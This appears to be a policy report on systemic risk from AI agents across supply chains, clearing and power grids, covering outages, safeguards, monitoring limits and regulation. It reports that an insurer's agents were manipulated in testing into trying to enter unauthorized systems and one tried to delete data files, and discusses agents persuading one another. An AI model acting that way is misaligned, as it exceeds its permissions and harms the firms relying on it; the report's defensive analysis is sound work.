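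Earlier warnings could help firms prepare for storms while keeping stocks low. In the typhoon simulation, an order took four days to arrive, so only orders placed by day 12 could pass the port before it closed. The warning came on day 11, which left two days to place them. Joo and colleagues note that some weather models now track storms up to ten days ahead. A warning on day 8 would leave five days, enough to spread a few extra units over several small orders, though the warning would be less certain.

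The case for AI is therefore stronger in routine ordering, where mistakes are frequent enough to learn from. Long and colleagues' results support this, as does the field experiment at JD.com, in which a neural network reduced storage costs and stockouts. For rare events, the typhoon results suggest that a better forecast may do harm unless the agents also learn how little to change their orders. Terra responded by about the right amount, so language models don't always overreact, but even Terra's chain gained nothing from the warning.

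### What happened when ordering platforms stopped

Ordering agents also depend on the software that records what is in stock. On 21 November 2024, ransomware disrupted a hosting service run by Blue Yonder, whose products include demand forecasting, automatic ordering and warehouse management. The attack hit conventional systems and was not an AI failure. According to Blue Yonder's *Customer Update* (2024), several affected customers were back online by 1 December and a significant majority by 12 December.

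Customers' experiences differed widely, as ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers* reported:

| Company | What the attack affected | How the company coped |
|---|---|---|
| Morrisons, a British supermarket chain | Warehouse systems for fresh food | Backup systems |
| Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain | Not specified | Contingency plans, with service restored within five days |
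| Starbucks | Staff schedules and records of hours | Manual workarounds in its cafés |
| Gap and Walgreens | Nothing | No workaround needed |

Morrisons also turned to manual ordering, according to The Stack, and warned the shops it supplies that availability of some products could fall to 60%. Its chief executive, Rami Baitiéh, told reporters that the company could not see its stock levels for four days (LBC, 2025). Yet availability had still not fully recovered by 29 January, ten weeks after the attack. A wrong stock record can outlast the outage. If the system shows 250 kettles and the shelf holds 150, the system reorders too late. If the record is too low, the shop orders too much and may have to throw some away. Baitiéh listed both availability and waste among the problems.

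The damage to sales was modest. Growth at established stores slowed from 4.9% to 2.1% in the quarter of the attack, then recovered to 3.9% in the next, according to Morrisons (2025). Morrisons had separate computer problems at Christmas, so the attack does not explain the whole slowdown.

The American grocery distributor UNFI lost more of its business at once. It supplies 30,000 shops and deals with 11,000 suppliers, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). After a cyberattack on 5 June 2025, it took its customer ordering systems offline. UNFI (2025) said most of its warehouses were shipping again by 13 June with the help of manual workarounds, but it did not announce the return of its core ordering systems until 26 June. Fortune (2025) reported that many shops went without certain items, and the company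 put its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million.

Manual work kept food moving in both cases, but it is slower, so delays can continue after the fault is fixed. Suppose a warehouse handles 10,000 orders a day with its software and 4,000 by hand. After a week of manual work, it has a backlog of 42,000. If the restored software can process 12,000 orders a day while 10,000 new ones arrive, the backlog takes three weeks to clear. During those weeks deliveries take longer, so the shops' ordering agents raise their stock targets, as the kettle shop did when its lead time grew from two weeks to three. The extra orders they place to reach those targets add to the backlog.

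## Which design choices keep a local fault local?

If a warehouse can still ship 4,000 orders a day by hand, a software failure won't stop it altogether. Most safeguards act earlier, and each blocks a particular way for a fault to spread. Using a second model makes common-cause failures smaller, and capping payments limits contagion, but neither does much to stop forty agents from selling together when they all correctly read the same price.

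### Different models, two suppliers and staged updates

A second model helps only to the extent that it fails at different times from the first. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found that the correlation between any two models' successes and failures was about 0.38 to 0.65. No two models failed on exactly the same problems, so combining them would still help.

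How much a second agent's check helps depends on the stakes. Suppose two agents each make a mistake in 0.5% of cases, and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4. By the earlier formula for shared errors, both are wrong in about 0.2% of cases. The second agent will therefore be wrong on about two in five of the first agent's mistakes and may approve them. This supports the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendation that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

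A buyer can easily overestimate how different two models are. Tieman and Markou warn that the number of suppliers is a poor guide to how much models differ. They also found that choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not reduce shared failures once they controlled for how much the answers differed in structure.

Two vendors can depend on the same cloud, as in the kettle factory's case, and the link may be less direct than it was there. Suppose a clearing member buys margin agents from two vendors. The first runs its software on its own servers but sends every question to a model in one cloud region. The second rents computers from a different cloud company, but its software signs in through a service in that same region. Neither contract mentions the region. If each vendor is independently down 0.1% of the time, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If half of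 each vendor's downtime comes from the shared region, they are down together for more than four hours a year.

CISA advises operators of physical equipment to make suppliers disclose where they host their AI models and which software components their products contain. Operators should also ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. A supplier can change its host after signing the contract, so the buyer also needs notice of changes. Operators can test more directly by blocking the hosting region's addresses on a quiet weekend and checking whether both agents stop.

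Staged updates limit how many users a faulty release reaches, as the CrowdStrike failure showed, but the first stage has to be long enough to expose the fault. If an update makes an agent misread one margin call in 1,000, a pilot that handles 100 calls has about a 10% chance of encountering the error. It would need about 3,000 calls to have a 95% chance. A pilot that ends before the last day of a quarter will also miss any fault that appears only on that day.

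The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving an agent autonomy in stages. The agent would start with low-risk tasks and gain more access as it proved reliable, and the firm would keep an earlier version ready to restore. The firm would lose some of the savings it bought the agent for. An agent's good record on small payments is also only partial evidence that it will handle large ones well.

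### A fallback that does not need the failed part

The backup server at FirstEnergy failed in 2003 because it inherited the same stalled program as the main one. Less obvious dependencies can have the same effect. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance on isolating vital equipment, lists services that control systems often share with a company's office network, including sign-in, storage, backups, clock signals and the directory that turns a computer's name into its address. A control room that loses one of these may stop working even though its own machines have not failed.

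The guidance recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a test of one may miss some dependencies. Suppose two control systems normally get the time from the office network, and each can get it from the other in an emergency. Both pass the test if engineers disconnect them from the office network one at a time, but disconnecting both at once leaves neither with a reliable clock.

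TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* describes the American counterpart of this programme. CISA tells operators to assume that telecommunications, the internet and suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to their control networks. Under those assumptions, operators can't rely on a fallback plan that begins with a call to the vendor's help desk. Even if the phones work, other operators will be competing for the same engineers and fuel.

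An independent fallback is expensive because the operator must pay for duplicate services it rarely uses. The operator must also keep those services up to date, or the fallback may contain an outdated list of bank accounts when the operator needs it.

### Smaller compartments and narrower permissions

Segmentation can reduce the reach of a contagious fault from 80% of a system to 20%, as the earlier calculation with four segments showed. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates how an operator could tighten it during an attack, using an invented electricity transmission company:

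1. Block access to control systems by staff working remotely.
2. Block remote access by staff on the company's own premises.
3. Cut every link between the control network and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other companies' control networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company defines the trigger for each step in advance. Isolation interrupts automatic communication with neighbouring utilities and dispatchers and forces staff to work by hand. Isolating at every alarm will therefore disrupt the company's own service, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This example is a plan, with no record of how it performed. The 2025 AWS outage offers some real-world evidence for segmentation, since most of the damage stayed in one region, but it also showed how a shared sign-in service can weaken the separation between regions.

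Agents add another kind of link because they can persuade one another. Nagaraj and Lee argue that firms therefore have to limit who may send messages to whom, and that nobody currently does this. They also suggest that an agent should be able to distinguish its owner's instructions from text sent by another agent, and that a request from another agent should never carry the owner's authority. For example, a kettle factory's agent could read a distributor's claim that the factory's head office had approved a payment, but would still have to ask head office.

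Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking permission at each request instead of once when the agent starts, and issuing temporary credentials for high-impact actions. Agents should not be able to extend their own permissions or write to the logs. However, the guidance also proposes a central service to make permission decisions. This can create a common-cause failure, because every agent that depends on the service stops if it fails.

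A limit on what an agent can commit works even when nobody understands why the agent went wrong. It has to cover the agent's total as well as each transaction. If Dealer A's agent is limited to 200 units per order but gets stuck in a loop, it can still buy 200,000 units in 1,000 orders. Limits that are sensible for each firm can add up to a dangerous total. If forty clearing members each let their agents sell $50 million of bonds an hour, the agents can together sell $2 billion in a market that absorbs $100 million. Twenty battery fleets with a limit of 50 megawatts each can add 1 gigawatt to the grid's demand.

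Only an exchange, a clearing house or a grid operator can set the overall limit. Chan expects AI companies to offer spending limits, revocable permissions, previews and undo functions, because customers want to control their agents. He sees weaker incentives to build safeguards against systemic risk, since few customers choose a product by its effect on everyone else. He also warns that default spending limits could be too high.

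A limit that is too low can cause a failure. If Dealer A's agent can pay at most $50 million a day and the CCP calls for $60 million in a crisis, the limit blocks a valid payment. Someone with the authority to raise the limit must be available before the payment deadline.

### Varied settings and automatic pauses

Giving devices different settings can prevent a correlated response, while using separate suppliers or firewalls does not. Suppose the 200,000 home batteries from the earlier example start charging at prices spread evenly over a five-cent range, instead of all at one price. A one-cent fall within that range starts 40,000 of them charging, which adds 200 megawatts of demand instead of 1 gigawatt.

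A sudden fall through the whole range still starts all of them, so varied settings work best against small signals. A random delay, like the one for British car chargers, would also help with large signals. The best real-world evidence for this approach comes from Germany, which replaced a single cut-off for solar panels with a gradual response. The variety may not last with agents that learn, because if one setting saves households more money than the others, each agent will move towards it.

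An automatic pause stops everyone long enough for people to find out what is happening. Stock exchanges already halt trading after large price falls, and Chan proposes similar "circuit breaker" protocols that would temporarily restrict AI agents in an emergency.

The prospect of a pause can make people act sooner. Suppose an exchange closes for the day when prices have fallen by 7%, and they are already down 5%. Dealer A needs cash for a margin call. Selling immediately costs it $300,000 more than waiting for a better price, but if the exchange closes first, missing the call will cost it $2 million. If p is the chance of a closure, selling now is cheaper when

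p × $2,000,000 > $300,000, or p > 15%

Dealer A's sale pushes the price closer to the limit, which raises p for every other seller. AI agents could repeat this calculation continuously, and those with similar forecasts would reach the same answer at about the same time.

One example, which involved no modern AI agents, is a rule that China's stock market introduced in January 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 and 7 January, prices reached the second limit within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the rule probably accelerated the fall rather than caused it.

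A clearing house could weaken the incentive to rush by extending its payment deadlines whenever the exchange closes. Another option is to slow agents down instead of stopping them, for example by capping how much each can sell in an hour. Restarts also need care, because if 500 car chargers all resume when a pause ends, they create the jump in demand that the pause was meant to prevent. Pausing payments is riskier, because banks waiting for incoming money would run short, as they do when other banks hoard cash.

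### Why monitoring cannot reduce some losses

Nagaraj and Lee argue that when an action is irreversible, monitoring that detects it afterwards cannot reduce the risk, however good the monitoring is. Their Theorem 2.11 considers many agents that can each take a harmful action costing D. In ordinary conditions, an agent takes it with probability b. A shared shock occurs with probability p, and a share g of the agents is vulnerable to it. During the shock, a vulnerable agent takes the action with the higher probability s. Prevention of strength c, between 0 and 1, removes that share of the increase. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent in the worst cases approaches

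D × b + D × g × (s − b) × (1 − c) × p / (1 − t)

As before, t is 99% if the worst 1% of cases count, and p is at most 1 − t.

Suppose a wrong payment costs $1 million, b is 0.1% and s is 50.1%. The shock has a probability of 0.5%, and 80% of agents are vulnerable. The formula gives $1,000 + $200,000 × (1 − c).

| Change to the system | Average loss per agent in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|
| None | $201,000 |
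| Ten times as many monitors, all acting afterwards | $201,000 |
| Half as many vulnerable agents | $101,000 |
| Prevention that removes 90% of the increase | $21,000 |

The result about monitoring follows almost directly from the assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee assume that monitoring happens only after the action, that it does not change the chance that an agent takes the action, and that nobody can reverse the harm. Monitoring therefore changes neither how often losses occur nor how large they are, so it cannot appear in the formula. The theorem's more informative results are that adding agents does not help either, and that halving the share of vulnerable agents helps as much as preventing half the increase.

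Reducing that share is harder if agents influence one another. If each vulnerable agent makes 0.8 others vulnerable on average, a system that starts with 2% vulnerable agents ends up with about 8%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that limiting which agents may contact one another is a third way to reduce the loss.

The theorem's assumptions fit a single payment that is final as soon as the agent sends it, but they exclude a series of payments that a monitor could stop partway through. Knight Capital's faulty router kept trading for 45 minutes. A monitor that stopped it after one minute could not have reversed the first trades, but it would have prevented most of the others. The assumptions also exclude warning signs that an agent may show before it does anything irreversible, such as repeated attempts to exceed its limit.

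#### Why a delay changes the result

A delay between a decision and the irreversible step gives staff time to cancel errors that monitoring detects. Suppose a monitor reads the payment log every ten minutes and recognises 90% of wrong payments, and staff need three minutes to cancel one. If payments are final at once, staff cannot stop any of them. If the bank holds each payment for five minutes, staff can cancel only those that the monitor reads within two minutes, which is one in five. The monitor recognises 90% of these, so staff can stop 18% of wrong payments. With a 15-minute hold, staff always have enough time and can stop 90%.

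As c in the formula rises from 0 to 0.18 to 0.9, the loss in the worst cases drops from $201,000 to $165,000 to $21,000. The monitor is the same in all three cases. A person's approval before the payment works the same way, because the payment cannot become final until that person has checked it.

Nagaraj and Lee accept this, but they classify a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a commitment made in stages as prevention because each changes what the agent can do. This makes their claim narrower than it first sounds. They also consider monitoring decisive for actions that people can still reverse. The practical lesson is to build in the delay before paying for better monitors.

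Adding monitors may help little if they share a source. Nagaraj and Lee show that monitors face the same limit as a panel of similar models, so five monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. Five monitors that read the same log are also all vulnerable to one forged entry. If all five count payments but none checks who receives them, they will miss an agent that sends the usual number of payments to a thief.

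A 15-minute delay would be harmless for most invoices but could make a bank miss a payment deadline. A power-grid relay that waited 15 minutes to isolate a short circuit would be useless, so delays suit planned actions but not emergency protection.

### An agent that decides and one that only proposes

Fixed rules can check an action faster than a person can. In this design, the agent proposes an action, and conventional software carries it out only if it passes every check. The table traces one settlement instruction and one switching order, each containing a mistake.

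| | Settlement instruction | Switching order |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants to do | Pay Dealer B $5 million for bonds | Open a breaker on feeder 7 so that a crew can work, and move its 5 megawatts of demand to feeder 8 |
| The agent's mistake | It believed a forged email about a new bank account | It used an old reading of 4 megawatts for feeder 8, which now carries 7 |
| If the agent decides freely | The $5 million goes to a thief, and the payment is final | Feeder 8 carries 12 megawatts against a limit of 10, and its relay disconnects both districts |
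| What the rules check | Does the account match a list that only staff can change? Do both dealers' records agree on the trade and the price? | Does the current load plus the transferred load stay within the limit? Does the crew's work permit name this feeder? |
| Result with the rules | The software blocks the payment, and a clerk phones Dealer B | The software blocks the order, and an engineer chooses another time |
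| What the rules could miss | A correct payment to a dealer that is about to fail | A permit that names the wrong feeder |

The rules work here because they use information the agent cannot alter. If the agent could edit the account list or supply the load reading, a faulty action would pass the same checks. The rules also don't test whether an action is wise, as the last row shows.

Duco's reconciliation platform is a working example of this division. According to A-Team Insight's *Duco Unveils Tool-Surface Architecture to Make Agents Auditable in Post-Trade*, Duco's chief executive, Christian Nentwich, argues that letting a model do everything would be very expensive and leave no record of how it made its decisions. Duco's software logs each time an agent uses one of its tools. The log shows what the agent did, but not necessarily why.

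One client used the agent to rebuild a 15-year-old spreadsheet program, and the agent found several errors the client had not known about. An agent that only makes proposals can therefore do more than save time. But this is the vendor's own example, and Nentwich admitted that the effect on daily work was still unknown.

Financial firms already apply the same principle to conventional trading. Nagaraj and Lee cite hard limits that block an oversized order before it reaches the exchange, because nobody can undo a completed trade. For physical equipment, CISA is stricter and advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

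Staff must update the rules behind the checks whenever an account, a feeder or a contract changes, and an outdated rule blocks valid actions. Shared rules can also cause a common-cause failure. If forty clearing members used the same rule-checking software and an update made it reject every payment, all forty would miss their margin calls even if their agents were working correctly.

### Approval, fail-safes and working by hand

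CISA's voluntary December 2025 guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of physical equipment unless a person is involved. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the company's existing procedure for approving changes. The guidance warns that if the AI changes control settings directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it. It recommends using safety limits and readings from separate sensors to bring in a person when something looks wrong.

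The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an agent that mistakes a payment for a routine one would also decide that nobody needs to look at it.

People can approve only a small share of what agents do. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each review lasts two minutes, reviewing them all requires about 42 people working eight hours each. If only the riskiest 1% need approval, one person can review them in less than half a working day, but the safeguard then depends on the rule that selects that 1%.

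CISA recommends that operators decide in advance how poorly an AI must perform before they stop using it and revert to conventional automation or manual control. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and contracts should let the operator switch off AI features. CISA also prefers designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back into that network.

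To preserve manual skills, staff should practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or their own senses. The guidance gives no results from tests of manual operation, so the best evidence comes from attacks on conventional systems.

The clearest success was in Ukraine, where attackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors in December 2015 and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attackers had also damaged remote-control equipment, and staff were still operating some breakers by hand two months later.

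Manual work kept food moving after the attacks on UNFI and Morrisons described earlier, but recovery took weeks rather than hours. The Ukrainian crews had a simpler task, because a breaker is either open or closed, while warehouse staff have to know what is on thousands of shelves.

All these companies had staff who still knew the work. None of the incidents involved a firm whose AI agents had done that work for years, and such a firm would probably recover more slowly. It could check how well its staff would cope by turning the agents off for one ordinary day and counting how many margin calls, switching orders or deliveries the staff completed.

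## What do regulators require, and what do the rules miss?

As of December 2026, most binding rules require companies to keep important services running, manage their suppliers and report serious failures. They apply whether an AI agent, a conventional program or a clerk causes the failure. Most guidance written specifically for AI is voluntary, and the main EU duties for AI in power networks do not start until December 2027. Hardly any rules cover the combined behaviour of many firms' agents.

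| Rule or guidance | Who has to act | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International principles for market infrastructures | Clearing houses and payment systems | Binding where national law adopts them |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and 19 technology suppliers | Binding |
| UK regime for critical third parties | Nine suppliers to finance | Binding |
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices for AI | Financial firms | Voluntary |
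| NERC's Level 3 alert on computational loads | North American grid companies | They must reply, but the advice is not an enforceable standard |
| US order on standards for computational loads | NERC, which has to write them | No duty on the data centres yet |
| EU AI Act, rules for critical infrastructure | Makers and users of AI safety components | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| CISA's and the Australian Signals Directorate's guides | Operators and other firms that use AI | Voluntary |

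### Two hours to recover

CPMI and IOSCO, the two bodies behind the proposed margin measure, published the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* in 2012. Under these principles, a clearing house should plan to restart its critical computer systems within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of that day. The principles are not legally binding, but many countries have written them into law. EU rules give a CCP at most two hours to recover its critical functions, and US rules require clearing agencies to plan to restart their most critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption.

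A fast restart can be unsafe. Suppose a faulty agent has changed 500 of a clearing house's 100,000 position records. If the clearing house restarts from a backup made after the fault, it restores the errors too and calls the wrong amount of margin from the affected members. In their 2016 guidance on cyberattacks, CPMI and IOSCO asked clearing houses to use judgement about restarting if that could make matters worse.

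The two-hour aim also covers only the CCP's own systems. If an update stops the agents of 30 of its 40 members from paying margin, the CCP's computers are still running and it has nothing to restart. Its default rules apply instead, and they exist mainly for members that have run out of money. Under the principles, a CCP should monitor the risks that its main members and suppliers pose, but the principles do not mention members that share an AI model.

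### Which suppliers do financial regulators oversee?

Since January 2025, DORA has required EU financial firms to manage technology risks, test their resilience, report major incidents and control their dependence on suppliers. It also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. The criteria for designation include a supplier's systemic importance, its role in essential financial activities and the availability of alternatives.

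The authorities named 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the officials gave no timetable.

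An overseer can demand information, inspect a designated supplier and make recommendations. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €365 billion, the maximum is €10 million a day. The fine doesn't apply if the supplier cooperates but rejects a recommendation. National authorities can respond to a rejection by ordering financial firms to suspend their use of the service, but only as a last resort. The supplier has 60 days to answer a recommendation, so this procedure is too slow to help on the day an update fails.

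The supplier's legal structure may weaken the regime further. The list includes some EU subsidiaries of American companies, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. An EU subsidiary may sell the service while engineers elsewhere decide when to update it.

Britain has a similar regime with a shorter list. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were parts of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, 2026, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and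 Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

The British list includes cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI models, but the Treasury limits oversight to specific systemic services, so designating a company does not automatically cover every model it offers. The government expects the list to stay short. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, but the government has designated only the cloud providers.

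The case for designating AI developers has become stronger since the 2024 figures on British firms' suppliers. A newer survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). That figure does not show how many of those systems depend on the same developer, which a regulator would need to know before designating one.

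In both regimes, financial firms remain responsible for risks from their suppliers. That gives Dealer A a reason to choose its agent's vendor carefully, but Dealer A cannot inspect a model developer it has no contract with. The United States has no equivalent list of designated technology suppliers, although its banking regulators can examine companies that provide certain services to banks. The SEC reviewed DTCC's plan to use one cloud provider because DTCC had to notify the SEC of the change, not because the SEC supervises the provider.

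### What supervisors ask about AI agents

The most detailed international advice on AI in finance is the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published in draft in June and in final form on 15 October. Four of its 12 practices concern the governance of the whole firm, and the other eight cover the life of an AI system, from the choice of model to human oversight and dependence on suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) stresses that the practices are voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

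The final version is stricter about agents than the draft. In it, the FSB tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warns instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The change is sensible because an agent told to clear a payment queue might delete it, which a new employee would not normally do. In a case study in the final report, a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents weren't authorized to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

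A firm could follow all 12 practices and still own one of forty agents that sell at the same moment. The practices mention concentration among suppliers, but each firm assesses only its own risks. Only a supervisor can compare firms, and the FSB's 2025 survey suggests that few authorities are equipped to do so. Many asked firms about third-party AI, but only a few collected data on whether AI leads firms to trade in similar ways. Some authorities considered these correlations together with their analysis of shared suppliers, an approach that would miss agents that run on unrelated models but react to the same price.

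Routine monitoring is also limited. The Financial Stability Board found that just over a third of the supervisors who responded had AI-related reporting in place. Most reporting exercises were voluntary for firms, and most were occasional rather than regularly scheduled. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in September 2026 that the growth of AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

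A supervisor with the right data could run a basic check for correlation without much difficulty. Suppose forty agents each sell bonds in 5% of ten-minute periods. If they acted independently, two would sell in an average period, and ten or more would sell together only about once in 50,000 periods, or once in four years of eight-hour trading days. If the supervisor saw ten sell together every month, it would know something was linking them. To find out whether the link was the model or ordinary market news, it would also need to know which model and version each agent used, and how firms without agents traded in the same periods.

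### Power: standards for the data centres, not for the AI inside them

In May 2026 NERC, the North American grid-reliability body, issued an alert about data centres and other large computing sites at Level 3, its highest level, which it reserves for actions it considers essential. Grid companies registered with NERC must report what they have done in response, but the recommended actions lack the force of a reliability standard. Violating a standard can cost an American company more than $1 million a day. Data centres do not have to register with NERC merely because they use a lot of power, so the alert went to the companies that connect them to the grid rather than to their owners.

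The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) moved towards binding rules on 16 July 2026, six days before the larger of the two Virginia disconnections. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) orders NERC to file one or more new or modified standards by 31 December. NERC must also file criteria for deciding which sites must register, according to FERC's *Summaries July 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026). NERC had published a first draft of such criteria in April and planned another round of comments for August, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026).

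This order imposes no new duties on data centres yet. It obliges NERC to write rules (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*), and FERC must approve a standard before it can bind anyone. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) adds that the order does not immediately register every site. The firm expects compliance to depend partly on protection settings and backup systems, which made the Virginia sites disconnect together.

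NERC has to file a plan for a second phase of standards, according to *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). More fundamentally, the order treats a data centre as a large and sensitive consumer of electricity, whether it trains language models or mines cryptocurrency. It does not address AI agents that help control rooms or schedule home batteries. Federal reliability law excludes local distribution, so the states are responsible for regulating the 500 car chargers on one transformer. New York's inventory of utilities' AI is a start, but it covers one state and only requires companies to disclose what they use.

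#### Do the cybersecurity rules reach AI in a control room?

NERC's existing cybersecurity standards can cover AI even though they don't mention it. They apply to computer systems whose failure or misuse would harm the main grid within 15 minutes. An agent that could open breakers on a high-voltage line would meet this test, so the utility would have to control access to it and manage changes to its software. An agent that forecasts tomorrow's demand probably would not meet it, even though an error of 2,000 megawatts could leave the grid short of power the next evening.

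The standards were also written for equipment that a utility controls. If the agent depends on a model that a supplier hosts and updates, the utility may be unable to test each change before it takes effect.

The rule on reporting cyber incidents gives a utility one hour to report a successful attack on the systems it covers, but it does not apply to a supplier's honest mistake. Another standard requires a report within about a day if, for example, a main control room loses all its monitoring or control for 30 minutes. An agent that keeps working but gives bad advice would trigger neither report until the advice caused a serious disturbance.

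### The EU AI Act's narrow definition

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of electricity, gas, heating or water supply, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

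Much of the coordination described so far would fall outside this definition even after 2027. An AI system that stops a transformer from overheating is clearly a safety component. A system that charges batteries when power is cheap has a commercial purpose, so it would qualify only if its failure endangered people or property. The Act's financial categories cover credit scores and life and health insurance for individuals, but not margin or settlement, and purchasing agents are not on the list.

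The Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine them if they refuse. But the Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible". A day-long blackout might not qualify unless it also seriously harmed people, property or the environment.

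### No supervisor for the supply chain

Many regulators oversee parts of a supply chain, but none is responsible for coordination. A food agency checks that chicken is safe to eat, a transport authority checks drivers' hours, and a competition authority looks for price-fixing. If twenty purchasing agents all order from the same thermostat maker, they break none of these rules.

The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, covers food wholesalers, couriers, certain manufacturers, electricity companies and operators of public car chargers. But its transport section does not cover ordinary road hauliers, and its definition of an online marketplace requires sales to consumers. A platform that matches factories with lorries might therefore be exempt, unless it counts as some other kind of digital service. Since May 2026, another EU law has let the Commission ask firms about stocks and production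 during an emergency. That could help in a shortage lasting weeks, but governments have to activate the emergency powers first.

| | Clearing | Power | Supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone supervises the whole service | Yes, for each clearing house | Partly, with local distribution often separate | No |
| A standard sets a recovery time | Two hours | Not for the grid as a whole | No |
| Participants must hold reserves | Margin and a default fund | Generating reserves | Only for a few goods, such as oil |
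| Someone can see most transactions | The clearing house | The control room, on the main grid | Nobody |

Most supply chains have days to correct a mistake and many possible suppliers, so the lack of supervision shown in the table is less alarming than it looks. The lack is more serious where a few distributors serve most shops, as UNFI's customers found when its ordering systems went offline. An authority could supervise those distributors without supervising every order in the supply chain.

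### One bad update on 3 December

A fault that crosses sectors is the hardest test of these rules. Suppose three users in the EU use agents from different vendors, all running on the same developer's model. At 5 a.m. on 3 December, the developer releases an update that makes the model read 03/12 as 12 March. The developer is not on DORA's list of critical suppliers.

| | Clearing house | Electricity company | Freight platform |
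|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Twelve members' agents think today's margin is due in March | An agent overlooks today's repairs and charges batteries through a weakened feeder, which disconnects | The agents book 3,000 of today's lorries for March |
| Who must be told | Financial supervisors, within 4 hours of a firm classing the incident as major and 24 hours of noticing it | The national cybersecurity authority, within 24 hours if the disruption is significant | Customers, if their contracts require it, but perhaps no authority |
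| Who can stop the agents | Each member, or its supervisor | The company, or the national authority | The platform |
| What the authorities see | Late payments by solvent firms | A local power cut | Nothing |

The reports the law requires would probably arrive too late to help. If the members miss a nine o'clock deadline and need five hours to decide that the incident is major, their first reports can arrive as late as six in the evening. The clearing house would know about the missing payments at once, because it is owed the money, and would have to decide long before six whether to declare twelve defaults.

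The early reports might not reveal the common cause either. The twelve members could name five different vendors, and they would not have to explain the cause in full until about a month after the intermediate report. The electricity company would report to a different authority on a different form. It might first suspect a faulty feeder, which would be correct but incomplete.

The quickest way to stop the fault would be for customers to complain to their vendors and the vendors to call the developer. No single authority could order an immediate halt in all three sectors. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn comes closest, but it was designed for investigations. Financial and cybersecurity authorities can give orders to the companies they supervise, but this would take at least two separate decisions and still not cover the freight platform.

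An immediate halt could also do more harm than the fault. If 1,000 firms use the model and the date error affects 50 of them, switching the model off also interrupts service at the 950 unaffected firms. Returning everyone to the previous version would fix the error for the 50 and disrupt far fewer of the others. None of the rules discussed here clearly requires a developer to keep that version ready.

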